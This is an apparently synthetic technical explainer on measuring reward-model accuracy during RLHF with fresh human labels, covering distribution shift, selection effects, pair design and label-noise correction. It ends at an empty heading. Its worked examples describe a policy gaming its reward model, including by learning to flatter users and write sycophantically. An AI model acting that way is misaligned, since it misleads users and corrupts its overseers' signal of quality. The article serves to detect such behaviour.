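# Measuring reward-model accuracy during RLHF with fresh human labels on the current policy's outputs

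## Why a reward model can stop agreeing with people during training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, called the policy, on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which response they will choose. Training then pushes the policy towards responses that the reward model scores highly. Developers need a reward model because training requires far more judgements than people can supply. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained each policy on two million scored responses but collected at most about 60,000 human comparisons per task.

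A reward model can stand in for human judgment as long as it ranks responses roughly as people would. But it learns from an earlier model's responses, and every training update changes what the policy writes. The direct check is to have people compare fresh responses from the current policy, then count how often the reward model agrees with them.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

RLHF usually starts from a model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Three steps follow.

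The first step is to collect comparisons. The starting model writes two or more responses to each prompt, and people say which are better. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labellers ranked four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

In the second step, developers fit the reward model, usually on the assumption that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_0$ is then

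$$P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A score gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Fitting consists of minimising the ranking loss over the labelled pairs, where $y_w$ is the response that the person preferred and $y_l$ the other:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

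A pair that the reward model ranks correctly with a gap of 2 adds 0.13 to the loss, and a pair that it ranks wrongly with the same gap adds 2.13. The loss depends only on differences between scores. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that it therefore leaves absolute scores undetermined. Adding 100 to every score, for example, would not change the loss. Developers choose the zero point by convention. For InstructGPT, they shifted the scores so that answers written by labellers averaged 0.

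The third step is reinforcement learning. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (commonly proximal policy optimisation, PPO) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big],$$

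where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally the starting model. The second term is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of outputs has moved from the starting model's: it is the average, over responses that the policy writes, of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. A response that has become ten times as probable as it was at the start contributes 2.3 to that average, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the price. In a typical implementation, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the score arrives once, at the end of the response, while the penalty accrues token by token.

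*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives two reasons for the KL penalty: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. So the people who built these systems expected the reward model to fail on outputs far from its training data. The penalty slows the policy's movement toward such outputs but does not make the reward model more accurate on them. In the simulations of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the penalty had an effect similar to stopping training early.

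Developers can also return to the first step and gather new comparisons of the improved policy's outputs. For InstructGPT, they did this only partly. Most comparisons came from the supervised models, and some came from policies already trained with PPO.

### Accuracy depends on whose outputs people compare

It is tempting to speak of the accuracy of a reward model as if it were a fixed property, like the weight of a stone. But accuracy is an average over pairs, and the pairs have to come from somewhere. For a reward model $r$ and a policy $\pi$,

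$$A(r,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0,y_1\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{r \text{ ranks } y_0, y_1 \text{ as the person does}\}\big].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the two rankings agree and 0 otherwise, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of prompts. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses this definition with a known reward function in place of the person. A reward model has a separate accuracy for each policy $\pi$ that responses are sampled from. When $\pi$ is the starting model, the accuracy is roughly what developers report when they finish fitting the reward model, and when $\pi$ is the current policy, it is called on-policy accuracy.

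The dependence on $\pi$ is easiest to see with a scorer that cannot change, such as ROUGE, a formula that rates a summary by its word overlap with a reference summary. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, ROUGE agreed with labellers on about 57% of pairs from supervised models, but on only about 50% of pairs from models trained with human feedback, which is no better than chance. Some of the drop may come from comparing better summaries that are closer in quality, but the agreement rate still depends on both the scorer and the policy.

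Low on-policy accuracy matters because training pushes the policy towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. Over-optimisation is training that keeps raising the reward model's score while quality, as people judge it, stalls or falls. In the same study, labellers judged summaries from policies trained harder and harder against one reward model, and its scores ended up negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

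### Two causes of decay

One cause is distribution shift. During training, the policy starts to produce responses unlike those in the comparison data, and the reward model has to extrapolate to score them. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) explain in *RLHF Deciphered* why extrapolation goes wrong. Labelled responses are a tiny fraction of those a language model could write, so many scoring functions fit the labels equally well, and the data can't determine which one is right. Almost all of these functions differ from people's preferences on some unlabelled responses.

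One might hope to fix this with more comparisons of the same kind. Ackermann and colleagues argue that even an unlimited supply may not be enough. Their argument assumes that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces human preferences exactly, which is surely realistic. Fitting is then a compromise, and the best compromise depends on which responses are common in the data. Let $\theta^\circ$ be the parameters with the lowest loss on the starting model's outputs, and $\theta^*$ those with the lowest loss on the current policy's outputs. On the current policy's outputs, by definition,

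$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{current}}(\theta^\circ) \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{current}}(\theta^*),$$

and extra labels on old outputs only bring the reward model closer to $\theta^\circ$. They illustrate the point with a toy problem in which an "output" is a point in the plane and the reward model is a network with four hidden units. The network ranked points well near the initial policy. Its accuracy dropped quickly as the policy moved, and the true reward rose at first and then fell. Four units is tiny by design, so the example supports the mechanism and says little about how large the effect is in a language model.

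Length is a more familiar example. Lang, Huang and Li (2024) note in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* that responses grow longer under RLHF, which they cite as a reason to expect a fixed reward model to become inaccurate. The larger reward model in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* was biased towards longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, whereas people preferred it 76.4% of the time. Such a bias does little harm when responses are of similar length, but it can do much more once the policy writes responses of lengths that are rare in the comparison data.

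The other cause is selection, and it needs no new kind of response at all. Every reward model scores some responses too highly, and training makes high-scoring responses more frequent, whether or not they deserve the score. The mathematics is short. Chaudhari and colleagues give the policy to which training with a KL penalty converges:

$$\pi(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

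The score is the sum of true quality and error, $r = q + e$. The exponential then becomes $\exp(q/\beta)\exp(e/\beta)$, so a point of error multiplies a response's probability by the same factor as a point of quality.

Suppose the starting model writes three kinds of response. Good responses (45% of outputs) have quality 1, and the reward model scores them 1. Plain responses (50%) have quality 0 and score 0. Flashy but wrong responses (5%) have quality −1 but score 2. The reward model correctly ranks 83% of pairs that mix two kinds, and it errs only on pairs that include a flashy response. With $\beta = 1$, the formula changes the shares to 58% good, 24% plain and 18% flashy, and accuracy on mixed pairs falls to 49%. Accuracy falls even though the scores are the same and every response was already possible at the start.

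Distribution shift can also happen without selection. If developers fine-tuned the policy on sea shanties, without using the reward model, its outputs would drift away from the comparison data and the reward model's accuracy might well fall, even though nothing had selected for errors. In ordinary RLHF, both happen together. But selection does not always lower accuracy. If quality and error are independent and both follow normal distributions, the exponential weighting raises the average of each without changing their spreads. Over-scoring then grows, while the share of correctly ranked pairs stays the same.

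A reward's accuracy doesn't have to decay during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked all 25,600 responses in a training run against an answer key. Average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below true accuracy for all 100 steps. The model was small, the run was short, and the task had checkable answers, whereas judging which of two essays is better leaves more room for error. Still, the result is a reason to measure accuracy rather than assume it has fallen.

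### Why a fixed test set misses both

Suppose developers set aside 200 labelled pairs of responses from the starting model before training starts. The reward model gives the higher score to the preferred response in 144 of them, or 72%. If they repeat the test after a thousand updates to the policy, or at any other checkpoint (a saved version of the policy), the result will still be 144. The test uses the same pairs, labels and reward model each time, so changes to the policy can't affect it.

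Then they sample 200 new pairs from the current policy and have people label them. The reward model's preference matches the human label on 126 pairs, or 63%. Both figures are correct for the same reward model on the same day.

The old pairs can't reveal distribution shift because they contain none of the new responses. They also can't reveal selection, because they keep over-scored responses at their old frequency. In the example of the flashy answers, such answers would still make up 5% of a test set from the starting model when they made up 18% of the policy's output. A larger test set of old pairs would estimate the 72% more precisely but fix neither problem. The old test could not have shown the nine-point difference, though that difference does not yet establish accuracy decay, since closer pairs or noisier labels would also lower the count.

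### One labelling round

A labelling round produces one on-policy accuracy figure for one checkpoint. It goes as follows.

1. Save the current policy as a checkpoint, and note which version of the reward model is in use.
2. Draw prompts from the distribution on which the policy trains.
3. Sample two responses to each prompt from the checkpoint, with the same sampling settings as in training.
4. Score both responses with the reward model and store the scores where labellers cannot see them.
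5. Show each pair to a person in random order and record which response the person prefers.
6. Count the pairs in which the preferred response has the higher score, and divide by the number of labelled pairs.
7. Keep these pairs out of the reward model's training data at least until the count is done.

A labelling round at the very start of training, with the same instructions and the same pool of labellers as later rounds, gives a baseline accuracy for those rounds.

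Much of the setup for this measurement has existed since the first RLHF work on language models. Ziegler and colleagues gathered labels throughout training, and at a constant rate they showed labellers sets of four responses, two from the starting model and two from the current policy. They used those labels to estimate the current policy's win rate against the starting model, not the reward model's accuracy.

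A human win rate is the share of comparisons in which people prefer the policy's response to one from a fixed reference. It evaluates the policy and is calculated without the reward model. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports both a win rate and a measure of reward-model accuracy. People preferred the smaller feedback-trained model's summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time. The reward models agreed with people's preferences 62% of the time on pairs in which both summaries came from feedback-trained models.

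Mean reward, the curve that developers watch during training, is the average score of the policy's responses. It can be computed without human raters, but it is circular as evidence of quality because training exists to raise it. As Chaudhari and colleagues formalize the problem, developers want the policy's average true reward to rise, but they can verify only that its average estimated reward has risen, which may mean little where the reward model is wrong. In the example with flashy answers, mean reward climbs from 0.55 to 0.94 while mean quality goes from 0.40 to 0.41. Mean rewards from different reward models also can't be compared directly, because the zero of the scale is a convention.

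Win rate can stay high for a while after on-policy accuracy falls, because a policy that improved early in training keeps those gains. People may still prefer its responses to the reference even when on-policy accuracy has dropped to 50%. At that point, the reward model's scores predict people's choices between the policy's responses no better than chance, so further training on those scores can't reliably improve the responses.

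## Choosing the prompts and response pairs to label

The labelling round described above takes two samples per prompt from one checkpoint, but developers can also form pairs in other ways, and the choice determines which errors the labels can reveal. Write $A(r;\pi_1,\pi_2)$ for the reward model's accuracy when one response in each pair comes from policy $\pi_1$ and the other from $\pi_2$. On-policy accuracy is $A(r;\pi_t,\pi_t)$, where $\pi_t$ is the current policy. The choice of prompts also matters. Razin, Wang and colleagues (*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, 2025) point out that the reward model scores only responses to training prompts during training, so accuracy on other prompts can mislead.

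### Three ways to form a pair

A same-checkpoint pair is two responses to the same prompt, both sampled from the current policy. Training makes a response more probable when it scores higher than usual for the policy on that prompt, so training depends on how the reward model ranks the policy's own responses. Labeling same-checkpoint pairs gives an estimate of how often that ranking is right.

A cross-checkpoint pair contains one response from the current policy $\pi_t$ and one from an earlier checkpoint $\pi_s$. Labels on these pairs estimate $A(r;\pi_t,\pi_s)$, which is how often the reward model correctly ranks new behaviour against old. They also give the current policy's win rate over the earlier one.

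To make a best-of-$n$ pair, developers draw $n$ samples from the current policy and pair the one with the highest reward with a typical one, such as another of the $n$ picked at random. The reward model has already ranked the highest-reward response first, so its accuracy on these pairs is how often people prefer that response. This estimates whether optimizing the reward further would still improve the responses. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows that the KL divergence between best-of-$n$ sampling and the policy is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.8 for $n = 16$. With $n = 2$, the method gives ordinary same-checkpoint pairs.

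### A policy that learns to flatter

Suppose the policy learns that opening an answer with flattery ("What a brilliant question!") raises its score. The starting model almost never does this. The reward model's bonus for flattery outweighs any other difference between two answers. People mildly dislike flattery and choose a plain answer over a flattering one 60% of the time. On all other pairs, the reward model agrees with people 70% of the time.

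Only mixed pairs, in which exactly one response flatters, can reveal the reward model's error in scoring flattery. The number of mixed pairs in a round depends on how often the policy flatters.

| Current responses that flatter | Mixed pairs: both current | Mixed pairs: current against starting model | Mixed pairs: best of 16 against another of the 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 5% | 54% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 53% |
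| 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Accuracy on same-checkpoint pairs falls from 70% at the start to 67% when 5% of responses flatter and 55% when half do, then returns to 70% when all do. A developer who ran labelling rounds only at the start and the end would see 70% both times and conclude that nothing had changed. On pairs of a current response and a starting one, accuracy falls from 70% to 40%. Best-of-16 pairs are the most useful early on, because the reward model picks the rare flattering answer whenever the batch contains one, but they don't help once every answer flatters.

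The final 70% is still correct. Once every response carries the same bonus, the bonus cancels out of the score gap, and the reward model still ranks the better answer higher 70% of the time. But same-checkpoint pairs can't show that training has led the policy to behave in a way people didn't want. Further training won't undo the habit either, because any plain answer the policy happens to write gets a much lower score.

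The choice of earlier checkpoint also matters. If the flattery spread between steps 400 and 600, responses from steps 800 and 1,000 will both contain it, so comparing them won't reveal the reward model's error. Comparing current responses with the starting model's will reveal any habit acquired since training began.

But cross-checkpoint accuracy can miss the error when the responses have really improved. Suppose the answers have also become more useful, so that people prefer the current response 70% of the time despite the flattery, while the reward model always ranks it first. Accuracy is then 70%, and again nothing looks wrong. Comparing the human win rate with the average preference probability implied by the score gaps, $\sigma\big(r(x,y_t)-r(x,y_s)\big)$, can reveal the error. If the average prediction is 95% and the human rate is 70%, the reward model overvalues something in the new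 responses, but this comparison doesn't identify what.

A real training run has come close to the extreme case. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using language models as judges to supply the preferences. In one run, 94% of the outputs from the policy's highest-rated checkpoint shared the same opening line. If the line is spread evenly over prompts, 88% of same-checkpoint pairs would contain it twice and only 11% would contain it once. The run shows that a habit can spread so far that few same-checkpoint pairs differ in it. It doesn't establish that the judge overvalued the line, and the ratings came from another model, not from people.

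### How Llama 2 and Anthropic formed pairs

For Llama 2-Chat, Meta's developers had labellers write a prompt and choose between two responses. To make the data more diverse, they sampled the responses from different variants of the model and varied the temperature. They also included the previous version of the model alongside the newest one in the next round of annotation, to check that the new version had not got worse. This comparison cost nothing extra because they were already paying for the labels. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar arrangement, in which each round used several models and two of them answered each prompt.

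Anthropic's labellers chatted with a model and chose between two responses at each turn, which came from either one model or two. Some of the data came from a system that showed the highest-scoring of several samples, usually 16. In the last phase of the project, Anthropic deployed several snapshots at once, taken from different points in reinforcement learning and from different rounds of retraining. This let the developers compare snapshots, and they hoped it would partly offset the narrowing of outputs that RLHF tends to cause.

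Both teams were mainly gathering training data, which benefits from variety, but variety complicates measuring on-policy accuracy. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that people who collect preference data use "on-policy" more loosely, for responses from the current family of models. If the two responses in each pair always come from different models, the data set contains no same-checkpoint pairs, however recent the models are. If four snapshots are in use and the interface draws one independently for each response, only one pair in sixteen has both responses from the newest snapshot.

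An easy fix is to record the checkpoint and temperature used for every response and to reserve a set number of pairs for the current checkpoint alone. Public preference data can't replace the reserved pairs. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open set of human comparisons, uses responses from 17 models and pairs two different models on each prompt. Accuracy on those pairs measures how well the reward model judges a mixture of outputs that the policy may never produce.

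### Fixed prompts or new ones

The simplest way to draw prompts from the training distribution is to set aside a random sample before training and use it in every round. A change in accuracy then can't come from a change in prompts, and developers can compare rounds prompt by prompt. But a fixed set contains no examples of tasks that developers add to training later, and it misses any tricks that the policy has learned only on the prompts it trains on.

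The alternative is to have labellers write new prompts in each round. These follow what people currently ask of the model, but their difficulty drifts. Meta asked its labellers for simple prompts at first and harder ones later. For Llama 3, it raised prompt complexity as the model improved, to target areas where the model lagged. This is sensible for training data, but if accuracy falls from 70% to 64% between two such rounds, the change in prompts may explain the whole drop. Developers who want both current prompts and comparable rounds should label a fixed core in every round, add a batch of new prompts, and report the two figures separately. The figures may differ, as Anthropic's results for held-out prompts and live conversations did.

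In multi-turn conversations, the earlier turns are part of the prompt, so how they were selected also matters. In Anthropic's interface, the conversation continued from the response that the labeller chose, which was the better of two in the helpfulness data and the more harmful of two in the red-teaming data. A user who gets one response per turn has a conversation without this selection. If the policy trains on ordinary conversations, the measurement should include contexts in which each earlier response was the only one sampled. Single-turn prompts avoid the issue but miss errors that appear only in longer exchanges.

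Lambert reports that it is an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the responses. The worry is sycophancy, in which a model flatters users or agrees with whatever they believe. In the flattery example, the person being flattered for asking a brilliant question may well reward the flattery where a stranger would not. A separate judge removes that temptation, but Lambert notes that splitting the roles makes live multi-turn collection impractical, since the conversation has to wait for the judge.

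### Temperature, blinding and order

Sampling temperature $T$ changes each next-token probability $p$ to a value proportional to $p^{1/T}$. At $T = 0.5$, a choice between two tokens at 80% and 20% becomes 94% and 6%. A low temperature therefore makes rare outputs less likely to be sampled, including those that the reward model over-scores and that training will soon make common. A high temperature gives labellers more contrast between responses, but partly by producing responses that the policy would seldom write in training. So a labelling round uses the training temperature rather than varying it, as Meta did.

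Hiding the scores and the checkpoints' names is not always enough to keep labellers blind. Anthropic's labellers noticed that the system that picked the best of several samples took longer to reply, and Lambert observes that speed affects how intelligent a model seems to users. Generating all responses in advance and showing both at once removes that clue. Style is harder to hide, and after twenty cross-checkpoint pairs a labeller may have worked out that the more flattering responses come from the newer checkpoint.

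Displaying the two responses in random order protects against a labeller's habit of favouring one side of the screen. Suppose a labeller picks the left-hand response without reading in one pair out of ten, and the reward model agrees with careful judgements 63% of the time. With random order, measured accuracy is 62%. If the software always put the higher-scoring response on the left, measured accuracy would be 67%, and the increase would come entirely from the display order. When the judge is a model, developers can have it compare each pair in both orders. Raychev and colleagues did this and discarded pairs on which the verdicts cancelled out. Randomising is better for human labellers because they remember what they have just read.

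### When the policy repeats itself

If a policy produces responses of kind $k$ to a prompt with probability $p_k$, two samples are of the same kind with probability $\sum_k p_k^2$. With three equally common kinds, this probability is 33%. If training raises one kind to 90% and reduces the other two to 5% each, it rises to 82%. The labeller is then comparing two versions of the same answer in most pairs sampled from the same checkpoint.

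Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the loss of variety in Olmo 3, a family of open language models. They sampled 16 responses per prompt at successive stages of training and estimated the effective number of distinct meanings in each batch. The average fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the final models, and to 1.3 on a set of school mathematics problems, while variety of wording held steady or rose. A filter that looks for matching text would therefore miss many pairs with the same meaning.

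Near-identical pairs may be common even in the baseline round, before RLHF begins, because supervised fine-tuning can reduce variety. In the Olmo 3 models trained to reason at length, it removed 62% of the base model's variety in meaning. Reinforcement learning then restored a little, though it rewarded answers that a program could check, not predicted preferences. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites more direct evidence on RLHF from summarisation, where training with PPO reduced variety both among responses to one prompt and across prompts. But the paper stresses that collapse is not guaranteed, and that some models are too varied on some data sets.

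Near-identical pairs give labellers little to go on and tend to lower accuracy. Raising the temperature is not a cure: Karouzos and colleagues cite work finding that it can't restore variety lost in training. Nor should developers quietly drop the pairs, because they are what the policy now writes. The better course is to count them, and the reward model's scores help without a single label. The variance of the reward on a prompt equals half the average squared score gap between two samples:

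$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big].$$

Razin and colleagues prove that low reward variance makes training slow, even with a perfectly accurate reward model. Shrinking reward gaps between responses are therefore a sign that training will slow, and that the next pairs may be harder to label.

### Pairs not drawn at random

Labels are expensive, and developers may prefer to spend them where they learn most, for instance on pairs with large score gaps. That is legitimate as long as they record the probability with which they selected each pair. Start from a pool of randomly sampled same-checkpoint pairs. Let $p_i$ be the probability of labelling pair $i$, fixed before anyone labels it, and let $z_i$ be 1 if the reward model agrees with the label and 0 if not. The estimate for the whole pool, from the set $S$ of labelled pairs,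 is

$$\hat{A} = \frac{\sum_{i\in S} z_i/p_i}{\sum_{i\in S} 1/p_i}.$$

A pair with a one-in-forty chance of selection stands for forty pairs in the pool, and so counts forty times. Say the pool holds 8,000 pairs with small gaps and 2,000 with large ones, and developers label 200 of each. The selection probabilities are 0.025 and 0.1. If accuracy is 60% on the small gaps and 90% on the large, the raw count gives 75%. The weighted estimate is

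$$\frac{120/0.025 + 180/0.1}{200/0.025 + 200/0.1} = \frac{6{,}600}{10{,}000} = 66\%.$$

Without the recorded probabilities, nobody could calculate the 66% later. Because of the weighting, these 400 labels estimate overall accuracy only about as precisely as 285 drawn at random, but they give developers a much more precise estimate for large gaps.

Choosing which records to label adaptively can reduce the number of labels needed. *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records* (2026) tests this on votes from Arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers, and uses reward models to help predict the votes. When 30–50% of the records were annotated, adaptive choice needed 37–48% fewer labels than random choice to reach the same interval width. The paper estimated the value of a decision policy, not reward-model accuracy, so the saving may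 not fully carry over.

Reweighting can also, in principle, make old labels representative of a new policy's outputs. To avoid the expense and delay of collecting fresh human comparisons, Ackermann and colleagues refit the reward model on its original comparisons, weighting each pair by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. Weighting an old test set the same way would give an estimate of on-policy accuracy. But if both responses in a pair have become ten times as probable, the pair gets a weight of 100, and a few such pairs soon dominate the estimate. Weighting also can't correct for kinds of responses missing from the old set, such as flattering answers that only the new policy gives.

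Weighting cannot correct for pairs that had no chance of being selected. Accuracy on best-of-16 pairs should therefore be reported separately, because two low-scoring samples from the same batch are never compared. Dropping pairs after labelling causes a similar problem. Anthropic kept only comparisons in which the labeller expressed more than the weakest available preference, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* removed any sample that an annotator had marked as having no valid response. Accuracy on the remaining pairs leaves out near-ties in the first case and failures in the second. Both may become more common as the policy changes, so the results for each round should include how many pairs were dropped and why.

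## Label noise and mistakes that labellers share with the reward model

Measured accuracy is how often the reward model agrees with the labels, but some labels are wrong because labellers skim, click on the wrong side or miss a false claim. If these mistakes are random, they pull measured accuracy towards 50%, and developers can estimate by how much. If labellers make the same mistakes as the reward model, measured accuracy goes up instead, and more labels from the same people won't expose the problem.

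### Correcting for random error

Let $a$ be the reward model's true accuracy, meaning how often it ranks a pair as a careful judgement would, and let $e$ be the label error rate. The reward model and the label agree when both are right or both are wrong, so measured accuracy is

$$m = a(1-e) + (1-a)e, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad a = \frac{m-e}{1-2e}.$$

Developers can estimate $e$ by having two people label the same pairs. If both err independently at rate $e$, they agree with probability

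$$q = (1-e)^2 + e^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad e = \frac{1-\sqrt{2q-1}}{2}.$$

Suppose labellers agree with each other on 73% of pairs. Then $\sqrt{2q-1} = \sqrt{0.46} \approx 0.678$ and $e \approx 0.161$. A measured accuracy of 70% corresponds to a true accuracy of $(0.70 - 0.161)/0.678$, or about 79.5%.

The reward models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* predicted their own labellers' choices 72.4% of the time, and those labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. That agreement rate is not a ceiling on the reward models' score. If the labellers' errors were random, a perfect reward model would match their labels 84% of the time. Under the same assumption, the actual reward models picked the better response in about 83% of pairs and were still wrong on about one in six.

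Noise also distorts measured changes in accuracy between rounds. When labellers agree on 73% of pairs, a true fall of ten points appears as a fall of about seven. An increase in noise can also look like a decline in accuracy. In the earlier example, measured accuracy fell from 72% to 63% during training. If labellers agreed on 73% of pairs in the first round and only 58% in the last, noise alone would account for the whole fall. Developers therefore need to measure labeller agreement in every round.

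The calculation holds only if every labeller has the same error rate on every pair, labellers' errors are independent of each other and of the reward model's errors, and each pair has a right answer. Labellers must also be right more often than wrong, because the equation for $e$ has a second solution, 0.84 in this example, at which they usually pick the worse response but still agree with each other 73% of the time.

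*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method for training on noisy comparisons that uses the same divisor, $1-2e$, and also requires someone to supply the error rate. The guide suggests that error rates of 5–20% cover most real annotation, which corresponds to agreement between 90% and 68%. The estimate of agreement has its own sampling error. With 320 double-labelled pairs, an observed agreement of 73% has a 95% interval of roughly 68% to 78%, and this alone spreads the corrected accuracy from 77% to 83%. Dividing by 0.678 also widens the margin of error on measured accuracy by almost half, so developers need more labels when the labels are noisier.

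### How often labellers agree

Published rates of agreement on pairs mostly range from 63% to 80%. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report the low end in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which describes Anthropic's early assistant. *TaP* (2025) reports the high end and gives 60–75% as a range for comparison. Three other papers report rates in between: *HREF* (2024), a test of instruction following; *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models; and *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a comparison of instruction-tuned models.

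| Source | Who judged what | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers against crowdworkers, about 320 pairs of chat responses | about 63% |
| *HREF* | Screened annotators, four per pair, each against the others | 67.0% |
| *RMB* | Students, on helpfulness and on harmlessness | 70% and 86% |
| *How Far Can Camels Go?* | Two annotators per pair, 119 examples, ties allowed | 72% |
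| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Labellers of the summaries used for training | 72% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Labellers who supplied training data, and a separate group | 72.6% and 77.3% |
| *TaP* | Human annotators | nearly 80% |

High agreement doesn't prove that labels are good. OpenAI's separate group of labellers agreed with each other more than the training labellers did, although only the training labellers had passed a screening test. Agreement also depends on the kind of pair being compared, so developers can't reuse a figure measured on another kind. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, researchers agreed with each other about 80% of the time when comparing a supervised model's summary with a human-written one, but only about 65% of the time when comparing two high-temperature samples from a single policy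 trained by reinforcement learning. The latter were the hardest comparisons in the study, and measuring on-policy accuracy requires the same kind of pair, with both outputs from one checkpoint. With 65% agreement, a measured accuracy of 70% corrects to 87% rather than 79.5%.

Anthropic's 63% needs a further adjustment because it measures agreement between two different groups, researchers and crowdworkers. If their error rates are $e_1$ and $e_2$, agreement is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(1-2e_1)(1-2e_2)$. If the two rates were equal, both would be about 25%, but if the researchers never erred, the crowdworkers' rate would be 37%. Bai and colleagues also suspect that the sample was poor, since their preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) did several points worse on it than on the full test set.

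*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels are noisy in HH-RLHF, the data set Anthropic released, and under 4% in HelpSteer, which was also labelled by humans. An error rate of 39% is hard to reconcile with 63% agreement unless the researchers made almost no mistakes. The estimate may well include labels that other people would dispute as well as mistaken ones.

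Other studies report coefficients that subtract chance agreement. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) gives Gwet's AC2 as $(A_o - A_e)/(1 - A_e)$, where $A_o$ is observed agreement and $A_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. With two equally common options, 73% raw agreement would give 0.46. In the human evaluation for *Llama 2* (2023), three annotators judged each comparison on a seven-point scale. AC2 ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, with the low values coming from models with similar win rates. *Clarify User Expertise* reports 0.52 to 0.87 for five-point ratings of conversations. Both studies count ratings that are close but not identical as partial agreement, so neither range can be converted into a value of $e$ for pairs.

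Removing disputed samples also raises these coefficients. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports a weighted Cohen's kappa, a similar coefficient, above 0.8 in every subset. It attributes this to strict recruitment, quality control and the removal of samples on which annotators disagreed strongly. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a kappa of 0.389 for the data set's predecessor, HelpSteer2, with all the annotations kept. The two data sets differ in other ways, so filtering may not explain the whole difference. But an error rate calculated without the disputed pairs doesn't apply to a labelling round that keeps them.

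### Errors that cluster on close pairs

Labellers make more mistakes when two responses are similar in quality. Suppose half the pairs in a round are clear and half are close. Labellers agree with each other on 96% of the clear pairs and choose at random on the close ones, so they agree on 73% of pairs overall. The reward model matches the label on 90% of the clear pairs and, because the labels are random, on 50% of the close ones, so its measured accuracy is 70%.

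These totals match those in the worked example, but the corrected figure of 79.5% no longer follows. On the clear pairs, the correction gives 92%. On the close pairs, the labels are random and carry no information about the reward model. Its true accuracy over the whole round would be 71% if it is right half the time on the close pairs, and 92% if it does as well there as on the clear pairs. Correcting within groups of similar pairs is therefore safer, as is treating accuracy as unknown wherever labellers agree only about half the time.

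Repeated labels give some evidence of how strongly real errors cluster. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, single labels agreed with researchers' choices 72% of the time, and labellers agreed with each other at the same rate. If errors were spread evenly, the majority of three labels would agree with a researcher on about 78% of pairs. If labels on half the pairs were random, the figure would be only about 73%, because taking the majority of random labels doesn't make them more accurate. The measured rate was 77%, which suggests that errors in that data were spread fairly evenly. However, the study gives no margin of error for this figure, and agreement elsewhere in it ranged from 65% to 85%, depending on the labeller and the comparison.

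Averaging also helped in a different setting. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) reports that the reliability of a single person's ratings was only 0.49 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect, but that the averaged ratings were acceptable. However, better labels also raise measured accuracy, which makes a series of measurements harder to compare. In the worked example, switching from single labels to the majority of three would raise measured accuracy from 70% to 75% with no change in the reward model. Developers who adopt majority labels midway should keep reporting the single-label figure, which they can compute from one randomly chosen label per pair.

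### Disagreement that is not error

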